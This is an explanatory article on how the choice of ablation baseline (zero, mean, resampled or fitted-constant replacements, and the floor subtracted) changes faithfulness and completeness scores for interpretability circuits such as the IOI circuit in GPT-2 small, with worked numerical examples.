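# How the choice of ablation baseline changes interpretability completeness scores

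## What a recovery score measures and where the baseline enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers propose explanations of the form "these parts of the network produce this behaviour". To test an explanation, they replace the activity of all the other parts with something uninformative and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The replacement is called an ablation, and the result, usually a percentage, is called a recovery score.

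The score depends on the explanation, on what the experimenters substitute for the missing activity, and on which damaged network they count as 0%. The last two make up the baseline. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested several published explanations of language models under different ablation methods and concluded that the scores reflected the researchers' choices of method as well as the explanations.

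### Components, circuits and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, two kinds of unit do most of the computation. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Each unit reads from the residual stream, the running sum of earlier units' outputs, and adds its own output to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel through which any unit can influence any later one.

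A component is any part of the network whose activation an experimenter can replace: an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a learned feature (a pattern of activation that a separate tool identifies), or a connection between two parts. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The circuit's complement is everything else in the network.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits by ablation because such a claim can look convincing and be wrong. When the complement is ablated, the behaviour should survive if the circuit is enough to produce it, and should suffer if the researchers have missed something important. The reverse experiment ablates the circuit and leaves the complement running, to test whether the network needs the circuit. The first experiment tests what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)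 call sufficiency in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and the second tests what they call necessity. They add that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

When experimenters ablate an activation, they have to replace it with some value, because later components still read the residual stream. The replacement can be zeros, an average, an activation from another input or a fitted constant.

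### The running example: indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and looked for the circuit that performs it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

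"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance mainly by logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", the right name, gives a positive number when "Mary" scores higher, zero when the two are equal and a negative number when "John" scores higher. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

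Logit difference compares the logits of only two words in the vocabulary. The right name received an average probability of only 49%, although it was more likely than the other name on 99.3% of prompts. So an ablated network could keep its logit difference while becoming much less likely to predict a name.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has already appeared, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced only the outputs of attention heads and left all MLP blocks running, so their claim is about which heads matter.

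### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the network behaves like the original when only the circuit is left intact. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference was 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, and they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They did not subtract a floor, so a logit difference of zero counted as 0%.

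Later work usually subtracts the performance of a network in which everything is ablated:

**faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)**

Each term is a value of the same measure, here the average logit difference. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this formula with averages as replacement values. They subtracted the baseline because a network filled with averages over a task's prompts still has information about the task, but none about the particular input. They treated that network's performance as a kind of prior, so the score measures only what the circuit adds to it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the same formula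 after observing that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) notes that the normalisation typically keeps scores between 0 and 1. However, a circuit that does worse than the floor scores below 0, and one that does better than the full model scores above 1. GPT-2 small contains heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured a faithfulness of 1.486 on IOI for circuits found by an automated method, Edge Pruning, with averages as replacement values.

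Whether 149% is a good result depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics. One gives higher scores to circuits that perform better, and the other penalises circuits for scoring above or below 1. The second seems right for claims about how a network works, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

A score can also be very large because its denominator is close to zero. Barez and colleagues warn that ratios of this type become hard to interpret in that case. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent on single IOI prompts.

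A recovery score is based on an average, so even a score close to 1 can hide differences on individual prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 26-head circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation. But on the prompts where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, the circuit chose that name only 15.2% of the time. The circuit reproduced the model's successes and mostly corrected its mistakes. These corrections barely affected the average logit difference because the mistakes are rare.

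### Completeness

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still include only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. A researcher who finds the first circuit and ablates everything else will see full performance and no sign of the second. Similarly, when they ablated all the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

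Completeness is meant to catch this. It measures how little of the behaviour remains once the circuit itself is ablated:

**completeness = (circuit ablated − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)**

Under the formulas in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the parallel example, ablating the first circuit leaves the second working, so completeness is 1, the worst ordinary value.

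The original completeness criterion was stricter than the formula above, which covers only the removal of the entire circuit. Wang and colleagues required the circuit and the full model to stay close to each other after the removal of *any* subset of the circuit's components. There were too many subsets to test them all, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed little, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, 87% of the full model's performance. The circuit therefore failed the hardest of these completeness tests, although its faithfulness score was respectable.

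A circuit can also get a good completeness score because the network needs its components for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested this across six tasks and five models. They found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were necessary for most of the tasks but hardly specific to them. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

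Papers use "completeness" in different senses, so calling an explanation "90% complete" could be praise or a serious criticism. Barez and colleagues use the term loosely for how much of a behaviour the identified components account for, so a high value is good. They list loss recovered (the share of a gap in prediction error that an explanation closes) among its measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as another word for necessity and reports the raw accuracy that remains when only the complement is running, which should be near zero. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is ablated, which is one minus the completeness formula, so the best score is 1.

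### The two places where the baseline enters

Both formulas use the baseline in two ways. It supplies the replacement values in the ablated runs, and it sets the floor, which is the performance that counts as 0%.

To isolate the effect of the floor, we can hold the other numbers fixed. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit alone reaches 3.0, and ablating the circuit leaves 0.5.

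| Floor | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 67% | (0.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −17% |
| 0 | 3 / 4 = 75% | 0.5 / 4 = 13% |
| −2 | (3 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 83% | (0.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 42% |

The circuit is the same in every row, and it always falls short of the full model by 1.0. Faithfulness can also be written as 1 − (full model − circuit only) / (full model − floor), so lowering the floor divides this shortfall by a wider range and moves the score towards 100%. A circuit that falls short of the full model then looks more faithful, and one that exceeds it overshoots 100% by less. Completeness scores also move towards 100%, which makes them look worse because their target is 0.

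All three floors could arise in practice. If the replacement values are averages over prompts with many different names, nothing should favour Mary over John, and the floor should be near 0. This is probably why leaving the floor out had little effect on the original 87%. If the values come from a matched prompt on which the other answer is correct, the ablated network will favour the wrong answer and the floor will be negative. The floor can be positive when parts of the network that the experiment never ablates still carry some information about the answer.

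A few percentage points in the recovery score can decide whether a circuit counts as faithful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap between the corrupted run (the network's performance on an altered input that does not produce the behaviour) and the clean run. The circuit in the table falls below that threshold at all three floors, but with a floor of −3 it would score 86% and pass.

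The floor does not always come from the same operation as the circuit's score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) replaces ablated neurons with zeros and divides the circuit's probability for the right word by the full model's. It subtracts nothing, so the implicit floor is a probability of 0. Since no network can score below 0, this floor gives any circuit that falls short of the full model a higher recovery score than any other floor would.

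*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts a floor score, measured on a network where averages replace all attention heads and MLP neurons. But its circuit run replaces only MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards and leaves the heads intact. A circuit containing no neurons would still have those heads, so it might well score above 0%.

For simplicity, the worked example changes the floor but keeps the circuit's 3.0 fixed. In practice, changing the replacement values changes the 3.0 too. The circuit's components read a residual stream that contains the values substituted for the complement, so they compute something different when those values change.

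Zhang and colleagues report the faithfulness of the 26-head IOI circuit under three kinds of ablation, with the floor recomputed for each. Faithfulness was 0.956 with averages as replacement values, 0.906 with fitted constants and 0.644 with activations from another prompt containing three different names. On a second task, predicting the next argument name in a Python docstring, switching from averages to activations from altered prompts lowered the score of a hand-built circuit from 1.017 to 0.765 but raised the score of an automatically discovered circuit from 0.729 to 0.918. Because the score can move in either direction, no fixed correction could convert scores under one replacement value into scores under another.

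## Choosing the replacement value: zeros, averages or other inputs

A circuit's score changes with the replacement value because each value deletes different information. Zeros delete everything a component contributes. Averages and activations from other inputs delete only what varies between inputs and keep what all the inputs share. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that researchers often leave implicit, along with the reference set, which is the set of inputs that supplies the averages or substitute activations.

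### What each method computes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation into two parts:

**activation = average over the reference set + deviation on this input**

The average carries whatever the reference inputs share. The deviation carries what sets this input apart from them.

In zero ablation, the experimenter runs the model on a test input, replaces the component's output with zeros, which removes both parts of it, and lets the later layers continue. The method is simple and needs no reference set, but Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component.

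For mean ablation, the experimenter first runs the model on every input in a reference set and averages the component's activations. The experimenter then replaces the component's activation on every test input with this average. This removes each input's deviation from the average but keeps the average itself.

In resample ablation, the experimenter runs the model on another input, drawn at random from the reference set, and copies the component's activation from that run into the run on the test input. This also preserves the component's average activation, but it replaces the test input's deviation from that average with the other input's deviation. The activation still varies as much as usual, but independently of the test input.

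Under all three methods, the replacement value is statistically independent of the test input, so it gives the later layers no information about that input. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use this property to define total ablation. Their own method, which fits the constant that minimizes the loss, also has this property. All these methods therefore differ only in what else they preserve or add.

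### A component that outputs 4 or 6

Suppose a component outputs 4 or 6 with equal chance, and the rest of the network turns this value into a final output. The table gives the average squared error between the ablated network's output and the original one.

| Final output of the network | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| (value − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 |

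If the output is the value itself, and that value is 4 or 6 with equal probability, zero ablation is wrong by 4 or 6, for a mean squared error of 26. Replacing the value with its average, 5, is always wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. A resampled value is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, for a mean squared error of 2.

For a component with average m and variance v, the error is m² + v under zero ablation, v under mean ablation and 2v under resampling. Here m is 5 and v is 1, so zero ablation gives an error of 26, of which 25 comes from removing the average and only 1 from losing the information about whether the value was 4 or 6. Resampling gives twice the error of mean ablation because it removes the correct deviation from the average and also adds an incorrect one.

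If a component produces either 4 or 6 and the output is (value − 5)², the output is 1 in both cases. An ablation that tests whether the difference between 4 and 6 matters should therefore produce no error. Zero ablation changes the output from 1 to 25, a squared error of 24² = 576. Mean ablation substitutes 5, a value the component never produces, and changes the output from 1 to 0. Of the three methods, only resampling keeps the output at 1, because it substitutes a value the component does produce.

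These errors affect recovery scores. Suppose a network adds two independent components of this kind, and an explanation includes one of them. With averages, the error is 1 when one component is ablated and 2 when both are, so the explanation recovers 50% of the gap. With resampled values, the errors are 2 and 4, and the score is still 50%. The extra noise cancels because the fully ablated network, which sets the floor for the score, is also resampled. With zeros, the errors are 26 and 102, and the score rises to 75%, although the explanation still covers only half of the varying information.

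The error from lost constants also grows faster than the error from lost deviations as more components are ablated. Ablating ten of these components at once gives an error of 10 with averages, 20 with resampled values and 2,510 with zeros, because the missing constants all shift the sum in the same direction, while independent deviations partly cancel. Real networks are not simple sums, but the effect is relevant to faithfulness tests, which usually ablate most of the network.

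### Constants in trained language models

Some language models contain a few extremely large activations whose values barely depend on the text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They overwrote these activations at the layer where they first appear and measured the model's perplexity, a prediction error score where lower is better.

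Replacing the activations with zeros raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, while replacing them with their averages left it at 5.13. The activations carried almost no information about the text, yet the model could not work without them. An experimenter using zeros would call them essential, while one using averages would leave them out of every circuit. Both would be right, because the first experiment tests whether the model needs the activations at all and the second tests whether it needs them to vary with the text.

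Not every model depends on such constants. OPT-6.7B's perplexity was 10.99 whether the original activations were kept, set to zero or replaced with their averages. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models would break.

Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results when a component's average activation is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on grammatical test sentences, ablating the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon. In five of the seven models, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, and average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero. The correlation fell to 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero. So evidence from newer models that the choice hardly matters may not apply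 to GPT-2, the model used in much of the early circuit research.

Li and Subramani also found close agreement when they repeated their experiments with averages. At their main settings, accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits of neurons, depending on how they found the circuits. A high correlation means that the methods rank the ablations similarly, but the drops may still differ in size.

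The gap was much larger in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For models with at least 410 million parameters, zero ablation of connections left circuits with an accuracy of 0.5% or less. Mean ablation left them with between 14% and 68% across the models tested. The gap was probably larger than in Li and Subramani's result because more of the network was replaced. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit, a small part of the model, whereas testing a circuit on its own means ablating everything else, and each constant that zero ablation removes does further damage.

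### The reference set is part of the definition

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it states which inputs the mean is taken over. Suppose the component that outputs 4 or 6 does so only on prompts for one task, and outputs 0 on ordinary text. Its mean activation over the task's prompts is 5, so mean ablation gives an error of 1. If the mean is instead taken over a set that is nine-tenths ordinary text, it falls to 0.5, and the error on the task rises to 21.25. Resampling from the mixed set gives an error of 23.6. Both errors are close to the 26 of zero ablation, because the 5 is no longer constant across the reference set, where most outputs are 0.

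In the original IOI experiments, the reference prompts used the same sentence templates but contained three different names. All of these prompts call for a name next, so the averages preserve that information but remove which name appears twice. A circuit tested this way does not need the components that detect that a name comes next. Similarly, if every prompt in a task is Python code, averages keep the features that mark text as Python, so the circuit can leave out those features, whereas it would have to include them if the replacement values were zeros.

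Experimenters also have to decide whether to average over positions in the text. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each position. Li and Subramani did the same over corrupted inputs, but used an average over all positions wherever a test input was longer than any corrupted one. Separate averages preserve information about token position that a pooled average blurs. Owen and colleagues needed separate averages for the first token and the rest because massive activations differ so much in scale between the two.

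Resampling from a poorly matched reference set can damage a model's performance more than zeroing does. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. With half the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with averages and to 48% with zeros. It fell to between 18% and 27% when the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model.

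Pochinkov and colleagues attribute such losses both to the useful information that ablation removes and to the noise it adds by moving the network away from its usual activations. Most of the neurons they studied had activations centred near zero, which would explain why zeros and averages did so little extra harm. Their result is sometimes useful as a warning about resampling, but it concerns inputs that had very little in common with the test text, so it does not show that resampling from a well-matched set would be as harmful.

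### The case for resampling

The best-known defence of resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed for testing explanations of neural networks. *Causal Scrubbing* argues that when researchers say a component "doesn't matter", they can't mean that the network never uses the component's activations, because replacing those activations with huge numbers would wreck almost any network.

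Redwood Research proposed a weaker claim, that the behaviour may depend on the component having its usual range of activations but not on which activation goes with which input. Resampling tests this directly because it keeps the usual range and breaks the link to the input. Redwood Research argued that using zeros or averages tests a slightly different network from the one under study, and gave three ways this can mislead.

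A component's average activation can be off-distribution, meaning the component never produces it. For example, a component that outputs 4 half the time and 6 the other half has an average of 5. In two dimensions, a component's activations might form a ring, with the average in the empty middle. Training doesn't control how the later layers respond to a value that never occurs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) cited this argument and preferred activations from other inputs, partly because more projects already used that method.

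Resampling makes off-distribution activations less likely but does not rule them out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how they can arise when an experimenter replaces only part of an activation. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce off-distribution activations for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

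If two components normally move together, drawing their values from different inputs can also produce a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Causal Scrubbing* limits this by using the same random input for all the supposedly unimportant activations that feed into a given part of the network. Even then, the network still combines resampled activations with activations from the test input.

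An activation's distance from ordinary activations is a poor guide to how much harm the deviation does. Grant and colleagues point out that a deviation is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such mechanisms in four language models so that they would know which successful interventions relied on them. Two standard measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying those interventions on one task, and were at best weakly informative on the other.

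In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one task, for an optimised intervention that they had prevented from using the genuine signal. Their test could easily miss unusual combinations of individually normal values, and they studied attempts to change a model's answer rather than ablations of a circuit's complement. Still, the results suggest that the off-distribution argument is more useful for identifying a possible problem than for predicting how often it will distort a score.

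**Averages can shift performance in either direction.** Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a component is irrelevant to it, but setting the component to its average raises the network's output by 1. If the original output is 12, ablation raises the squared error from 4 to 9, so the component looks useful. If the original output is 8, the error falls from 4 to 1, so the component looks harmful. Using a value that the component produces on another input would leave the error at 4 in both cases.

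This kind of error seems the hardest to detect from a recovery score, because the shift can also cancel out in the average across inputs.

**Averages remove variation that the network relies on.** A three-module network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, might normally use modules 1 and 2. When module 2 is off, module 3 takes over and does almost as well. If module 2's average output is zero, then zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect on the rest of the network as dropout. Module 3 takes over, performance barely changes, and the experimenter concludes that module 2 was doing nothing.

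Resampling replaces module 2's signal with one from another input, so the module still appears active. Module 3, the backup, stays inactive, the network uses the wrong signal, and performance falls. The example is artificial, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that networks can compensate for missing components. Resampling should help most where the backup responds only to a missing signal, and less where it can also detect a wrong one.

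### The case for averages

A resampled activation removes the original information and also brings in another input's answer. Miller and colleagues show this effect in a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0% of the time. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the model was answering for the substituted athlete.

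The circuit on its own also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, because the circuit was meant to show where the model recalls the fact, not to include every component involved. But the 0% clearly reflects a competing answer as well as missing components.

Drawing the other athlete at random, regardless of sport, would bring the fully ablated model's accuracy back to about 33%. A score based on loss would still be affected, because the replacement activations can favor the other athlete's sport. A model that gives each sport a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. A model that gives 90% to a randomly chosen sport and 5% to each of the others is right equally often, but its average loss is 2.03. Replacing activations with their average usually produces something closer to the first case, which better represents a model that lacks the information.

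Supporters of averages also argue that using them isolates what differs between examples of a single task. This is a good reason to prefer averages to zeros, but resampling from the same reference set also isolates those differences. Unlike resampling, averaging gives a replacement that does not favour any particular example.

Experimenters can get some of both advantages by resampling many times and averaging the network's *outputs* before scoring them. In the example of the component that outputs 4 or 6, this gives errors of 1 and 0, matching the better method in each row of the table. The drawback is that they must run the network once for every draw.

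### The X-Proportion case

Nobody knows a trained language model's correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether an ablation method has found it. Miller and colleagues therefore used a network whose algorithm is known. It was made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. The network, called X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

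The network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block, but it uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's attention head. The disputed part is a direct connection from the input to that head. The head uses this connection only to get the position of each character.

The third character of a string is in position 3 whatever the text is. If a connection carries only positional information to an attention head, replacing its activation with one from another string (resampling) gives the head the same information and does not change the output, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the positional information and the network fails, so the connection has to be included. Averages computed separately at each position would lead to the same conclusion as resampling, while an average pooled over positions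 would destroy the information.

The disagreement had already affected a published comparison, in which Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They took the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct one, but ran the algorithms with activations from other inputs. Their own algorithm, ACDC, removes connections one at a time if doing so has little effect on the output. It scored 0.679 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, but recovered the circuit perfectly when run with zeros.

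Miller and colleagues kept the resampled activations and changed the reference circuit, removing the connection that is unnecessary under resampling. They also adapted the other two algorithms to ablate individual connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The algorithms' apparent weakness was largely due to a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

X-Proportion is tiny, and its constant and varying information are unusually easy to separate. Even in this simple case, with complete knowledge of the program, which circuit is correct depends on whether we decide that keeping track of position is part of the task.

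### Matching the value to the question

Zero ablation is useful for asking what a network needs to produce a behaviour from scratch, or what happens if a component is switched off entirely. Miller and colleagues recommend it for IOI if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name. What it identifies as necessary will include constants that serve many tasks, and a large drop in performance may come from losing them.

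Mean ablation suits the narrower question of which components supply the information that distinguishes one reference input from another, given everything those inputs have in common. For IOI, this means assuming that the next word is a name and looking for the components that determine which name it is. The main risk is that the average is a value the later layers never normally receive.

Resample ablation is suited to testing whether a behaviour depends on the link between a component's activation and the current input. It is the better choice when the network might respond to the absence of normal variation, as in the dropout example. A low score is harder to interpret, because the circuit may lack something important or the resampled activations may favour the answer to another input.

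The choice of replacement value can determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits had a small advantage on the group of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models the difference reversed. The paper attributes the advantage under resampling to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation.

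The most suitable replacement value is sometimes impractical. *Thinking Sparks!* studies models solving open-ended mathematics problems, where prompts vary so widely in length, content and stage of reasoning that there is no obvious set to average over. In a pilot using averages computed at each position, ablating five supposed reasoning heads lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five comparison heads. The study therefore used zeros, and treated large drops only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely.

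## Fitting the replacement value, and choosing it to do the most harm

Zeros, averages and resampled activations follow fixed rules, but researchers can also search for a replacement. In optimal ablation, they search for the value that least harms the network's performance. In adversarial ablation, they keep the circuit intact and search for the combination of ablations outside it that does the most harm.

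### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson developed optimal ablation to find out how well a model could have performed a task without a given component. They measure the damage as a loss gap, the average KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. It is 0 when they match and has no upper limit.

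An ablation can widen this gap through deletion, which removes information about the input, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information through the replacement value. A spoofed activation can make the model respond as if it had received a different input. It can also contradict the information in the intact components and push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

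Suppose a model receives two equally common inputs, distinguishes them using one component, and always gives the correct answer a probability of 100%. If the model merely lost this information, it would ideally give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead copies in the activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

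The component does produce the copied activation on some inputs, so a replacement can spoof without being off-distribution. Grant and colleagues pointed out that off-distribution values can also be harmless. Li and Janson think the usual worry about off-distribution values is too broad for internal components. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so changing almost any of them creates a combination that the network would never produce.

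### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation on every input with the same constant:

**optimal constant = the value of a that minimises the average loss gap when the component is fixed at a**

For the component that outputs 4 or 6, the best constant depends on the rest of the network. If the final output is the value itself, the best constant is the average, 5, and the squared error is 1. If the final output is (value − 5)², the best constant is 4 or 6, and the error is 0. Li and Janson show that the average is always the best constant when the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error. Optimal ablation extends mean ablation to networks where neither condition holds.

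No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss gap than the optimal constant. The proof is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss gap when the component is fixed at a.
2. Take any method that draws a replacement value A independently of the input. Knowing that A equals a then says nothing about which input the model is processing, so the average gap over the runs where A equals a is g(a).
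3. The method's overall gap is therefore the average of g(A) over the values it draws.
4. Each g(A) is at least as large as g at the optimal constant, so their average is too.

When the final output is the value itself, g(4) and g(6) are both 2 and g(5) is 1. Resampling draws 4 or 6, so g averages 2, while the optimal constant, 5, gives a g of 1.

Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under another input-independent method comes entirely from spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input. This makes "spoofing" a broad term. In the same example, zero ablation gives an error of 26, and 25 of that counts as spoofing, although most people would call it damage from a missing constant.

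The proof doesn't cover counterfactual patching, because a paired input resembles the test input and can carry information about it. It also doesn't cover averaging the network's outputs over many resampled runs. For example, if every constant makes the two-input model certain of one answer or the other, every constant gives an infinite loss, but averaging the outputs gives 50% for each answer and a loss of 0.69. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can't remove all spoofing, because some components may have no value that represents uncertainty about the input.

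There is no formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start from the component's average over the task and repeatedly adjust the constant to lower the loss on small batches of prompts, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent may stop short of the true minimum, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately.

### Results on GPT-2 small

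Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task. For counterfactual patching, they replaced the names in each prompt with other names chosen at random.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
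| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson's reasoning implies that spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the damage measured for the median component under mean ablation, and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual patching in how it ranked the components. Li and Janson consider counterfactual patching the best of the older methods when suitable pairs of prompts exist, so they count this agreement in favour of their own method.

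The two methods give similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times larger under counterfactual patching. A minority of components must therefore look far more important under counterfactual patching than under optimal ablation.

For circuits, Li and Janson counted connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Their search algorithm learns a probability of keeping each connection and can fit the constants at the same time. With 1,000 connections kept, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They ran a separate search for each method, so these figures compare the best circuits found under each method rather than one circuit scored four ways.

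Li and Janson also scored circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, one for IOI and one for "greater-than", a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had loss gaps 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found ones and loss gaps 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than. The hand-found circuits therefore look close to the best possible for their size only under optimal ablation.

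Li and Janson see this as support for their method, because the people who built those circuits had studied the mechanisms closely and had probably found the important components. But the fitted constants could also explain it. If they make up for whatever a circuit lacks, they will narrow the difference between good and mediocre circuits. Random circuits of the same size would be a useful check, since they should still score badly if the constants aren't compensating in this way.

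### Does a fitted constant measure the circuit or help it?

A constant carries no information about the current input, but it can change how the network behaves. Suppose a network has two routes to the right answer, and a gate that outputs 0 on every prompt in the task, which keeps the second route closed. A researcher proposes a circuit containing only the second route. Replacing the gate's output with zero, its average or a resampled value leaves it at 0, so the circuit fails, as it should. But gradient descent may set the gate to 1, which opens the route. The circuit then scores perfectly, although the network never uses that route for this task.

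Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate unused mechanisms. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, since they are spare mechanisms for IOI. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson did limit how much the constants could help by fitting one constant per component for all positions in the text. They also rejected a separate constant for each connection, partly because it might add to the model's computing power.

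More flexible replacements clearly can compensate for errors elsewhere. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders, which are simpler substitutes for a network's MLP blocks, to preserve the model's final predictions. Some were trained on the original network's activations, and raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations. When each transcoder received activations containing the errors of earlier ones, the increase was roughly 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with those errors did well on them but failed on clean ones. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these transcoders had learned to correct for each other's errors as well as to imitate the original blocks. A constant has much less room to do this, so the experiment shows that replacements can compensate for errors, but not how large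 the risk is for optimal ablation.

Fitted constants can reduce a circuit's loss gap and still lower its faithfulness score, because they can also improve the fully ablated network, which defines a score of 0%. Suppose averages leave a loss gap of 1 for the circuit and 4 for the fully ablated network, so the circuit recovers 75%. If fitted constants reduce these gaps to 0.5 and 1.6, the circuit recovers only 69%.

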